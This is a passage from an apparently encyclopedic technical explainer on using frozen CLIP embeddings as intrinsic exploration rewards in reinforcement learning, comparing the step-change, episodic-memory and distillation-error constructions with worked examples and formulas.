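# CLIP embeddings as an intrinsic reward for exploration in reinforcement learning

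## Intrinsic rewards and the CLIP encoder

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act through trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. This works poorly when rewards are rare, because the program may never come across one. Researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which the training system itself computes, for reaching states that are new in some sense. In 2022 two groups proposed measuring newness with CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) tested this in grid worlds, and *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested it in simulated 3D houses and cities. Both groups hoped to steer exploration towards states that people would describe differently, rather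 than states that differ only in their pixels.

### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward.

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* describes a small task that can serve as a running example. In this task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square on the other side. It has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and "done", although drop and "done" have no use here. An episode, or attempt, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken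 ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that reaches the goal in half the allowed steps gets 0.55.

The agent sees an area of 7 by 7 tiles, and its view stops at walls and closed doors. This is a partial observation, whereas the full state would include the room behind the door. A partial observation can be ambiguous. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that one image of a door may correspond to many places in a maze, each requiring a different action. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave their policy a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations and actions from step to step.

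The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is worth more. Discounting makes distant rewards very small, and the same reward is worth less than 0.01 after 500 steps.

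### Why random exploration fails

The extrinsic reward is the reward that the task itself gives. In the key-and-door task it is sparse, meaning it is zero at every step except the last step of a successful episode. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If the shortest solution takes 15 actions, a policy that picks each of the seven actions with equal probability will produce that exact sequence about once in 4.7 trillion attempts. Many longer sequences also succeed, so the real odds are far better, and in a very small grid the agent can reach the goal by chance. But the odds fall steeply with each extra room. Random actions also tend to cancel each other out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, which Murphy calls dithering. Until the first success, every episode returns zero, so the returns provide no basis for reinforcing one kind of behaviour over another.

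*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested an agent in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. With this reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With an added intrinsic reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

An engineer could instead reward intermediate steps by hand, for instance by paying for the key. This takes work for every new task and it can go wrong. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over without trying to win. An intrinsic reward avoids the task-specific design, since it uses no knowledge of the goal. The training system simply adds it to the extrinsic reward:

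$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

where $r^{e}_t$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{i}_t$ the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ a weight that the researcher sets. The weight is usually small, and a rough sum shows why. The key-and-door task pays at most 1 per episode, while the intrinsic reward arrives at every step. If it averages 1 over an episode of 200 steps, then even $\beta = 0.01$ brings in a total of 2, twice what the task can ever pay.

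### Rarity and prediction error

Intrinsic rewards for novelty come mainly from two sources. One is how rarely the agent has visited a state. If there are few enough states to list, the training system can count the visits $N(s)$ to each state $s$ and give a reward of $1/N(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. With the square root, the reward is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The count measures episodic novelty if it restarts with every episode and lifetime novelty if it runs through all of training.

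Visit counts are of little use when the states are images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent then visits most states at most once, so nearly every count is 1. The system instead needs a measure of similarity, so that it can treat a state as familiar when it is close to many earlier ones.

The alternative is to reward the agent for prediction error. A second network trains on the agent's experience as the agent learns, and predicts something about each state, such as the next observation. The error is small in states the agent has visited often. In a test on handwritten digits, the random-network-distillation study trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose, so the error behaves like a soft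 version of a count. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies this approach to agents built on vision-language models. The agent states what it expects next, and the reward grows with the embedding distance between that expectation and the actual observation.

However, prediction errors have causes other than novelty. Burda and colleagues list randomness in the prediction target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and an optimiser that fails to find a good fit. The noisy TV, a well-known thought experiment, illustrates the problem with randomness. An agent that is rewarded for failed predictions encounters a television showing white noise. The next frame never becomes predictable, so the television keeps producing reward after everything else has become familiar, and the agent stays in front of it.

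If the reward for arriving in state $s'$ is $-\log q(s')$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to that state, then even with a perfect model the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random it is. In a corridor with one possible next view, the reward falls to 0 once the model has learned that view, while a fair coin keeps giving a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every flip. A reward based on counts of raw images has the same weakness, because every frame of static is a new image.

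The large-scale curiosity study carried out this experiment by adding a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. One of several remedies is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for its prediction error.

### The problem of representation

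Rewards based on rarity and rewards based on prediction error both depend on how the system represents a state. When the agent in the room with the key turns left, nearly all 49 tiles of its view may change, even though it is still in the same room. Picking up the key changes only one or two tiles, but the agent can now open the door. Measured in pixels, the turn is a much larger change than picking up the key. Tam and colleagues raise the same problem for 3D environments, where two viewpoints of one scene can produce quite different images.

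Raw pixels also did badly in practice. The large-scale study compared four ways of representing images for a reward based on prediction error, and pixels performed poorly in every environment, probably, it suggests, because small irrelevant details dominate the error. According to the study, a good representation should be compact, so that prediction is feasible; sufficient, meaning that it keeps what matters; and stable, because a representation that shifts during training makes the reward shift too.

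Features learned during the agent's training are not stable. Training them beforehand would fix that, but Burda and colleagues noted that representative images of a game are hard to get before an agent has explored it, and images gathered by random behaviour mostly show the area around the starting point. Tam and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an agent needs to know which states are alike in order to explore, but can only learn this by exploring. They avoid the problem by using an encoder trained on other data.

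### How CLIP learns, and what it returns

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. They first tried to predict each image's text word by word. This was slow because people write all sorts of things next to a picture, so they switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their texts.

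A training step begins with $N$ image–caption pairs; Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$. The encoders embed every image and every caption, and a linear projection brings the results into one shared space. The system then compares each image with each caption by cosine similarity, which for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. CLIP's training compares every image in a batch with every caption, so a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ image-caption pairs gives $N^2$, or about 1.07 billion, comparisons. Only $N$ of them are real pairs, and the other $N^2 - N$ are mismatches. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches.

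The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, expresses this as two multiple-choice tests. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, with $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

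The left-hand fraction is the model's probability for the correct caption, given image $i$. The right-hand fraction is its probability for the correct image, given caption $i$. If both were 1 for every pair, the loss would be 0. The learned factor $t$ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100. Suppose there are only two captions, and the correct one has a similarity of 0.3 with the image and the wrong one 0.2. The correct caption then gets a probability of about 0.8 at $t = 14$ and more than 0.999 at $t = 100$.

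The exploration methods need to compare images with one another, but no term in this loss does so. Two images end up near each other only indirectly, because captions that suit one also suit the other. Tam and colleagues rely on this effect, arguing that human captions arrange the image embeddings around the features that matter to people. For embeddings of length 1, the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity between two images determine each other, since $\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,y)$. For example, two images with a similarity of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart.

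A frozen encoder's weights no longer change, so it always returns the same embedding for the same image. The encoder returns only this embedding, and the training system measures novelty by comparing it with something else, such as the embedding from the previous step, a memory of earlier embeddings, or another network's prediction of it. Gupta and colleagues used embeddings of 1,024 numbers in MiniGrid without training the encoder further, although MiniGrid's coloured squares look little like the images CLIP was trained on. Frozen CLIP embeddings are stable and compact, but whether they contain enough information for a given task has to be tested.

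In both 2022 proposals, the encoder only computes the reward. The policy learns its own image representation from scratch and doesn't need CLIP after training. Other encoders have appeared since. Zhai and colleagues replaced the loss above with a simpler one that is computed separately for each pair, and with batches of fewer than about 32,000 pairs, their models outperformed CLIP models trained on the same data. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 vision encoders with three language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They wanted to find out which metrics predict how well an encoder works with a language model, rather than how well it measures novelty.

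### The argument for CLIP novelty

Gupta and colleagues expect a CLIP-based reward to lead an agent to meaningful events such as picking up keys and opening doors. Tam and colleagues argue from how people use language. People describe situations alike when they differ only on the surface, use different words when the differences have consequences, and leave out what is irrelevant. A person would caption the noisy television "a TV with no signal" whatever the pattern of dots, so an agent that explores by such descriptions would soon move on. This example suits the argument better than a television that switches between channels with recognisable content, where the right caption changes with every switch.

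Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Distance between CLIP embeddings tracks differences in meaning.
2. States that are new in meaning tend to matter for tasks.
3. Paying an agent to reach such states therefore speeds up learning.

The evidence is mixed on whether distance between CLIP embeddings tracks meaning. *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) trained simple linear classifiers on frozen image features of indoor scenes to predict which objects were present, where they were, whether the agent could reach them and how much free space lay ahead. The classifiers did better with CLIP features than with features from an encoder trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. This shows that CLIP features contain the information, but not that it dominates the distance between two embeddings, which is all the intrinsic reward uses. *MARVL* (2026) plotted image embeddings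 from five simulated robot tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and found that the points clustered by viewpoint rather than by task. A semantic measure should discount differences in viewpoint, so this is a reason to doubt that distance tracks meaning, although a two-dimensional plot can distort distances.

The link between novelty and usefulness depends on the environment as much as on the encoder. Agents in the large-scale curiosity study scored well in many Atari games without ever receiving the game's reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers lay out levels to lead a curious player onwards. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. The task matters too. A frozen encoder groups states the same way for every task, but Tam and colleagues acknowledge that the useful grouping varies. Using a tool, for example, requires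 attention to what objects can do, while finding a route does not.

One of the intrinsic rewards that solved the nine-room maze used features from an untrained network with random weights. If an agent with a CLIP reward learns faster than an agent with no intrinsic reward, the reason may therefore have nothing to do with the semantic content of CLIP's embeddings.

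## Three ways to turn CLIP embeddings into a novelty reward

A training system can compare a new CLIP embedding with the previous step's embedding, a memory of the episode, or another network's prediction. All three comparisons come from earlier rewards that did not use CLIP. The CLIP versions keep most of each original formula and replace the encoder.

To compare the three methods, suppose that embeddings had only two numbers instead of several hundred. An agent looks down a corridor, and the view has the embedding (1, 0). It turns slightly, and the embedding becomes (0.98, 0.20). It then reaches an open door, (0.6, 0.8), and goes back to the first view, (1, 0). All the embeddings have length 1, up to rounding. A reward for semantic novelty should be small for the turn and the return, and large for the door.

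### Change between steps

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, rewarded the agent for actions that change its situation. The name stands for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, and the reward is

$$r^i_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the embedding of state $s$, and $N_{ep}$ is the episodic visit count, the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. The count is 1 on the first visit, so the reward for that visit is the full distance.

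In RIDE, $\phi$ is a small network trained alongside the policy to make two kinds of prediction. An inverse model predicts the agent's action from the embeddings before and after it, and a forward model predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. Neither prediction requires the network to represent things the agent cannot influence, so changes in those things should earn little reward. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel computed the distance between raw observations instead of embeddings, the agent solved none of their tasks. With the learned embedding, in a maze of seven rooms, opening a door earned an average reward of 0.049, compared with 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning.

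FoMoRL, the method of Gupta and colleagues, puts the frozen CLIP image encoder in place of $\phi$:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{clip}(o_{t+1}) - \mathrm{clip}(o_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

At each step the training system embeds the new observation $o_{t+1}$ and measures its distance from the previous step's embedding. It then increments the visit count and divides the distance by a function of that count. Without the inverse and forward models, the reward no longer filters out changes the agent doesn't control. CLIP is trained on image captions, which can mention a passing bus whether or not the viewer affected it, so its embeddings probably reflect the bus too.

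The distance in the formula depends on observations $o$, which may be partial, while the count depends on the underlying state $s$. In a small grid world, the system can count states exactly. For large or continuous environments, Gupta and colleagues refer to approximate counts, which again require deciding which states are alike.

On the walk, the agent gets 0.20 for the turn and 0.71 for finding the door. Returning to the first view is the largest step, at 0.89, and because this is the second visit, the reward is 0.89/√2 = 0.63, almost as much as for finding the door. The distance measures how much the view changes between steps, and the corridor looks very different from the door even though the agent has seen it before. Only the visit count reduces the reward for returning, and it does so slowly. The same step would still give 0.45 on the fourth visit and 0.09 on the hundredth.

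When Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained RIDE without the count in a maze of twelve rooms, the agent ended up going back and forth between two states. It never visited more than about ten different states in an episode, while the full RIDE agent reached about 100. FoMoRL beat RIDE on most of the MiniGrid tasks that Gupta and colleagues tried, but because its reward is a product of two factors, this result cannot be credited to the embeddings alone. *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models* (2024) aims to separate the two factors in FoMoRL's reward.

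### Distance to a memory

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, compared each new embedding with all the earlier ones from the same episode. Their method, NGU, starts every episode with an empty memory and adds an embedding at each step. The idea is to imitate a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits, in environments where no state ever repeats exactly. Each stored embedding counts as a fraction of a visit, and the fraction is larger the closer it lies to the new one:

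$$r^i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{f_i \in N_k} K(\phi(o_t), f_i)} + c} \qquad K(x,y) = \frac{\epsilon}{\dfrac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{d_m^2} + \epsilon}$$

$N_k$ is the set of the $k$ nearest embeddings in memory, $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distances to such neighbours, and $\epsilon$ and $c$ are small constants. An identical embedding counts as one full visit ($K = 1$), while one at the typical distance counts as about $\epsilon$ of a visit, or a thousandth if $\epsilon = 0.001$.

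For each new observation, the system does the following:

1. It finds the 10 nearest embeddings in memory and computes their squared distances.
2. It updates the running average with these distances and divides them by it.
3. It subtracts 0.008 from each result and sets negative values to zero, so that very small differences count as exact repeats.
4. It converts each value into a similarity with $K$, adds these up, takes the square root and adds $c = 0.001$.
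5. It pays 1 divided by the result, or nothing if the result is above 8.
6. It adds the new embedding to the memory.

With these published settings, the cut-off in step 5 never applies. Each of the ten similarities is at most 1, so their sum is at most 10 and its square root is at most about 3.16. The reward therefore cannot fall below about 0.32, however often the agent returns to the same view.

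With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $d_m^2$ held at 0.5, the rewards in the walk are 8.5 for the turn, 24.2 for the door and 0.99 for the return to the first view. Although the return's nearest stored neighbour is at distance zero, its reward is close to 1 because one exact match counts as one earlier visit and $1/\sqrt{1} = 1$. That is about 4% of the door's reward, compared with 89% when using step changes.

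The size of this gap depends on $\epsilon$, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give as 0.001 in their text and 0.0001 in their list of settings. With the smaller value, the turn earns 26 and the door 73, while the return still earns 1. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two values, and the choice changes the contrast between new and familiar views by a factor of three.

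The formula looks unlike RIDE's, but the two have more in common than it seems. If a single neighbour matters and it is fairly far away, the reward is approximately

$$r^i_t \approx \frac{\lVert \phi(o_t) - f_1\rVert}{d_m\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

so it is proportional to the distance. With $n$ neighbours at that same distance, it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This is again a distance divided by the square root of a count, except that the distance now runs to the most similar earlier views instead of to the previous step.

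NGU's original encoder outputs 32 numbers and, like RIDE's inverse model, is trained only to predict the agent's actions. Tam and colleagues replaced it with a frozen image encoder, either CLIP's or that of ALM, a similar model trained on another collection of captioned images. They call this LSE-NGU, for language-supervised embeddings, and it learned faster in their simulated house than NGU with the original encoder. The full NGU also multiplies the episodic reward by a factor between 1 and 5 that measures lifetime novelty, and it trains 32 policies with different weights $\beta$. LSE-NGU simplifies this by fixing the factor at 1 and training a single policy with one weight.

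Embedding memories have since been used to train language models. *ExTra* (2026) stores sentence embeddings of a model's earlier answers to each prompt and gives a bonus for answers unlike the stored ones. Only correct answers get the bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for finding new wrong ones. Exploration in a maze has no such check, because the agent has to pass through many states that don't solve the maze.

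### Distillation error

Random network distillation, or RND, stores no embeddings. Burda and colleagues begin with a target network $f$, whose weights are random and never change. A predictor network $\hat f$ receives the same observations and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the squared error:

$$r^i_t = \lVert \hat f(o_t) - f(o_t)\rVert^2$$

The predictor is trained on the agent's observations to minimize this same quantity, so the reward for a place shrinks as the agent revisits it.

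Tam and colleagues replaced the random target with a pretrained encoder and named the result network distillation:

$$r^i_t = \lVert \hat f(o_t) - \phi(o_t)\rVert^2$$

They describe the method for either CLIP or ALM, but ran it with a small ALM encoder of 26 million parameters. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about CLIP, although both models learn by matching images to captions.

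Suppose the predictor has trained only on the first corridor view and outputs that view's embedding, (1, 0), for everything. Its error is then 0.04 for the corridor from another angle, 0.80 for the open door, and 0 for the return to the first view. The error grows with the distance between the correct embedding and (1, 0). With a random target network, the error could be large even for another angle on the same corridor, because the network may give quite different outputs for the two views.

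Now let each further visit to the door close a fifth of the gap between the predictor's output and the correct embedding. The gap shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so the squared error shrinks to 0.64 of its size:

| Visit to the door | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6th | 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation error | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| $0.80/\sqrt{n}$, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

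A real predictor will not follow such a smooth curve, because it uses the same weights for all observations, so training on one changes the error on others. Two later studies examine how far the RND reward departs from a count. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) finds that the errors are uneven between states before training begins and later follow visit counts poorly. It instead distils a random distribution of targets and computes the reward from statistics of that distribution. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the reward converges. Neither method applies directly to a CLIP target, because CLIP gives a single fixed output for each image.

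A pretrained target also weakens one of RND's advantages. Burda and colleagues chose a target that the predictor could in principle copy exactly, so that a lack of capacity would not cause any error. Tam and colleagues use a predictor simpler than its target to save time and memory, and they report that larger targets are harder to distill. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from images whose embeddings are hard to copy, even if the agent has seen those images often.

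The predictor could also fail in the opposite way, by learning to copy the encoder even on images the agent had never seen, so that nothing new would earn a reward. Burda and colleagues raise this objection to RND and answer it with a test on handwritten digits, in which ordinary training did not generalise that well. But that test used a random target, and a caption-trained encoder like CLIP's has more regular structure for the predictor to learn, so their answer may be less reliable for CLIP.

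RND can also keep its random target and take its input from a pretrained network. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) does this with language models. It passes features from several middle layers to small frozen random networks, one per layer, and trains a predictor for each. It averages the prediction errors across layers to measure how new an answer is. Davoodabadi, Hashemi Dijujin and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *PreND*, similarly placed a random network on top of one pretrained on Atari games. In both designs, the pretrained network determines which inputs look alike to the predictor.

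### The three rewards side by side

The next table lists the rewards from the walk and adds a row for the open door in the eleventh episode, assuming the agent has taken the same route every time. Only the ratios within a column are meaningful, because the weight $\beta$ rescales each reward.

| Arriving at | Step change | Distance to memory | Distillation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor from another angle | 0.20 | 8.5 | 0.04 |
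| Open door | 0.71 | 24.2 | 0.80 |
| First view again | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Open door, eleventh episode | 0.71 | 24.2 | 0.01 |

The step change and the distance to memory both reset with each episode, so the door earns as much reward in the eleventh episode as in the first. This helps when the agent must cross familiar rooms to reach an unexplored one. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues object to purely lifetime rewards because they stop drawing the agent back to a state once it is no longer new, even if there is still something to learn beyond it. In Raileanu and Rocktäschel's twelve-room maze, the rewards from RND and from visit counts soon dropped to very low values, while the RIDE reward was still higher after 100 million frames.

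A novelty reward that never fades has a drawback, because the agent always has an incentive to explore. The full NGU handles this by giving the novelty reward a weight of $\beta = 0$ in one of its 32 policies, so that this policy pursues only the extrinsic reward. LSE-NGU has a single policy and no way to turn off the novelty reward.

The designer also chooses how long the memory lasts. In an experiment on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues emptied the memory only after every third episode. Keys are scarce, and each door uses one up. The agent learned to try a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes, and its score rose from about 14,700 in the first to about 34,000 in the third. But this worked only with hand-made state descriptions that included the number of keys. With the learned embeddings, the agent did not vary its choices,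 presumably because an extra key barely changed the embedding. With CLIP, too, a key in the corner of the screen would have to change the embedding enough for the memory to treat the state as different.

The constructions also differ in what they need to run:

| | Step change | Distance to memory | Distillation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version with a caption-trained encoder | FoMoRL | LSE-NGU | Network distillation |
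| Kind of novelty | Episodic, through the count | Episodic | Lifetime |
| What the system keeps | Last embedding and visit counts | Embeddings from the episode | Weights of the predictor |
| Effect of making all embeddings twice as long | Reward doubles | No lasting effect | Reward quadruples |
| Main work | One encoder pass per step | Encoder passes and a search for neighbours | Encoder and predictor passes, and training the predictor |

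Another method, used in *Just Cluster It* (2024), is to group embeddings into clusters and count visits to each cluster. The paper compared DINO, an image encoder that learns without captions, with a random network. In the game *VizDoom*, the random network did slightly better, converging after about 1.5 and 1.8 million steps on two tasks, against 1.7 and 1.9 million for DINO. DINO did better in Habitat, a simulator with more complex indoor scenes. A pretrained encoder seems to help more when the images are closer to photographs, though two environments are weak evidence for a general rule.

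### Distances, angles and scale

CLIP's training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, but all three rewards use Euclidean distance. The squared distance between embeddings $x$ and $y$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, so for embeddings of length 1 the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(x,y)}$.

The steps of the walk have similarities of 0.98, 0.75 and 0.6, which give distances of 0.20, 0.71 and 0.89. The square root magnifies small differences between similar images. A fall in similarity from 1 to 0.99 raises the distance from 0 to 0.14, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.59 adds only 0.01. In FoMoRL, an agent that keeps shifting its view slightly therefore gets a small reward at every step.

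However, none of the three formulas requires embeddings of length 1, and the FoMoRL formula uses the encoder's output unscaled. Without scaling, the distance between two embeddings depends on their lengths as well as their directions. For example, two embeddings that point the same way but have lengths 9 and 11 have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 2 apart. CLIP's loss depends only on directions, so training on captions gives the lengths no direct meaning. Scaling embeddings to length 1 first is a precaution that removes this part of the distance and takes little compute.

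Overall scale is easier to correct because $\beta$ can absorb it, but $\beta$ still has to be tuned. Gupta and colleagues could solve most of their environments with weights of 0.1 or 0.5 for RIDE and 0.02 or 0.005 for FoMoRL. For LSE-NGU with CLIP, Tam and colleagues used 0.029 for tasks of lifting and placing objects and 0.0083 for finding them. For network distillation with images, the corresponding weights were 0.000011 and 0.003, which differ by a factor of more than 270 between tasks in the same simulated house. Dividing by $d_m^2$ makes the distance to memory insensitive to the length of the embeddings, but it does not determine how much weight novelty should have relative to the task.

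Normalising the reward reduces the problem. Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because prediction errors vary greatly between environments and over the course of training. Tam and colleagues normalise all their distillation rewards with a rolling mean and standard deviation, and they also normalise the LSE-NGU reward in the simulated house. Subtracting the mean also penalises states that are less novel than average. The order of the steps can matter too. *ExTra* adds its novelty bonus only after normalising the task rewards within each group of answers, because adding it earlier would shrink or distort the effect of the task reward.

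Some systems estimate the future extrinsic and intrinsic returns separately, then add the estimates. Burda and colleagues do this with two value heads, which are separate outputs of the same network. The intrinsic return can then continue past the end of an episode. If it stopped there, an agent would lose all future novelty reward by dying, and might become too cautious to try a risky jump towards an unseen room. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained on the RND reward alone explored more rooms when the intrinsic return continued across episodes.

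### Keeping the encoder out of the policy

Like the CLIP versions, RIDE kept its embeddings out of the policy, but it did so to prevent the reward from altering them. Raileanu and Rocktäschel warn that the agent could otherwise increase its reward by pushing the embeddings apart, without doing anything different in the environment. A frozen encoder rules this out, but the separation still makes results easier to interpret. If an agent learns faster with CLIP in the reward, the improvement can't come from better visual features in the policy.

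Because of this separation, the agent cannot fully predict its reward. The reward for the same corridor depends on what is in the memory, which the agent does not see. The original NGU therefore gives the policy a recurrent network and the previous intrinsic reward as an extra input, so that the agent can keep track of what it has already visited.

The encoder still requires a lot of computation during training. Tam and colleagues note that good pretrained models are orders of magnitude larger than policy networks. They ran 256 copies of the agent in parallel to collect experience while a central learner updated the policy. A slow encoder delays the copies, which makes training take longer and may leave the learner with experience from an outdated policy. Each experiment took 8 to 36 hours on a small group of Google's TPU chips. In their simulated city, where episodes last 11,250 steps, they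 used the smaller ALM encoder to keep the time manageable.

LSE-NGU computes and stores an embedding only every 8 steps, so an episode in the city needs about 1,400 encoder passes instead of 11,250. The search for neighbours shrinks even more, from about 63 million comparisons per episode to about 1 million, because both the number of searches and the size of the memory fall by a factor of eight. The memory needs little storage. It holds up to 12,000 embeddings of 512 four-byte numbers, which take about 25 megabytes for each copy of the agent.

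The interval between memory entries affected learning as well as speed. Tam and colleagues call it crucial for the pretrained embeddings, although NGU's own learned embeddings worked at least as well when stored at every step. They suspect an interaction between the kernel $K$ and the smoothness of the learned embeddings. One plausible mechanism is that a pretrained encoder gives consecutive frames nearly identical embeddings. If the memory holds every frame, the ten nearest neighbours may all come from the last few moments, and the reward then measures how fast the view is changing more than whether the agent has been there before. Spacing out the entries lets older visits appear among the neighbours, but the memory can then miss a brief event between two entries, such as a glance through a door.

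### Two other uses of CLIP

A CLIP reward can also pay the agent for matching a description. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes methods that embed a goal, such as a sentence, and reward the agent by the cosine similarity between the goal and the current observation:

$$r_t = \cos\big(\mathrm{clip}_{\text{text}}(g),\ \mathrm{clip}_{\text{image}}(o_t)\big)$$

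Suppose the words "an open door" had the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the same as the picture of the door. With a matching reward, the agent would then earn 0.60 for the first view, 0.75 for the other angle, 1 for the door and 0.60 again for the return. If it stayed at the door, it would keep earning 1 at every step. Under FoMoRL it would earn nothing for staying, since the embedding would no longer change, and under network distillation its reward would fade. A matching reward replaces the extrinsic reward and needs someone to write down the goal, whereas a novelty reward uses no goal and no text encoder. With a matching reward, the agent may also find views that fit the words without doing the task.

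The other use is to give CLIP's features to the policy as visual input, as Khandelwal and colleagues did for robots in simulated homes. This can help an agent recognise what is in front of it, but it gives the agent no incentive to explore, and the encoder has to keep running after training. Tam and colleagues suggest that future work may benefit from combining the two uses.

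## Does the meaning help, or only the coarser description?

The caption "You can see a bed" fits thousands of different images. An exploration reward that treats them all as one state leaves the agent far fewer states to explore, which might speed up learning even if the images had nothing in common. Alternatively, captions may help because they group images whose differences would not matter to a person acting in the scene. Tam and colleagues designed experiments to tell these two explanations apart. If any coarse grouping is enough, a small random network could supply one, and CLIP's large encoder would be unnecessary.

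### Compact and sufficient representations

The two explanations correspond to two of the properties that Burda and colleagues want in a representation. It should be compact, leaving out irrelevant detail, and sufficient, keeping what matters. Raw pixels are sufficient but not compact. The features of an untrained network may lack either property. Features trained to predict the agent's actions are compact but may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

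Suppose a room has eight possible states: the agent faces the bed or the shelf, the lamp is on or off, and the agent's hand holds a toy or is empty. Sorting the states by the lamp or by what the hand holds gives two groups of four either way, so the two groupings are equally compact. But if the task is to lift the toy, only the grouping by what the hand holds is sufficient, because the lamp grouping puts "toy in hand" and "hand empty" together. Under the lamp grouping, an agent rewarded for reaching new groups would switch the lamp on and off and get no reward for touching the toy.

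### Two simulated worlds and a caption oracle

Playroom is a randomly generated house full of furniture and toys, where the agent has 46 actions for moving and handling objects. In the lift and put tasks, the agent is confined to one room with three to five objects, whose colours and sizes vary at random. A lift instruction names an object, and the episode ends as soon as the agent lifts anything, with a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for a wrong one. A put instruction asks the agent to place an object on a bed or a tray. In the find task, the house has three to five rooms, and the agent must stop in front of a teddy bear or a rubber duck hidden among many other objects. An episode lasts 600 steps.

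City is an outdoor world 270 metres across. Each episode has a new arrangement of shops, parks and buildings, and the light changes from morning to night during it. The agent can only move and look around, and it gets no extrinsic reward. Tam and colleagues divided the map into a 32 by 32 grid of squares, each about 8 metres wide, and counted how many different squares the agent reached in an episode.

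In both worlds, a program turns the simulator's internal state into a sentence. The study calls this program a language oracle because it has access to the true state. A Playroom caption lists the visible objects and mentions any object the agent is holding. A City caption describes whatever is straight ahead, such as a fire hydrant in a park, but does not reveal where the agent is on the map. The captions affect only the intrinsic reward, and the policy does not receive them as input.

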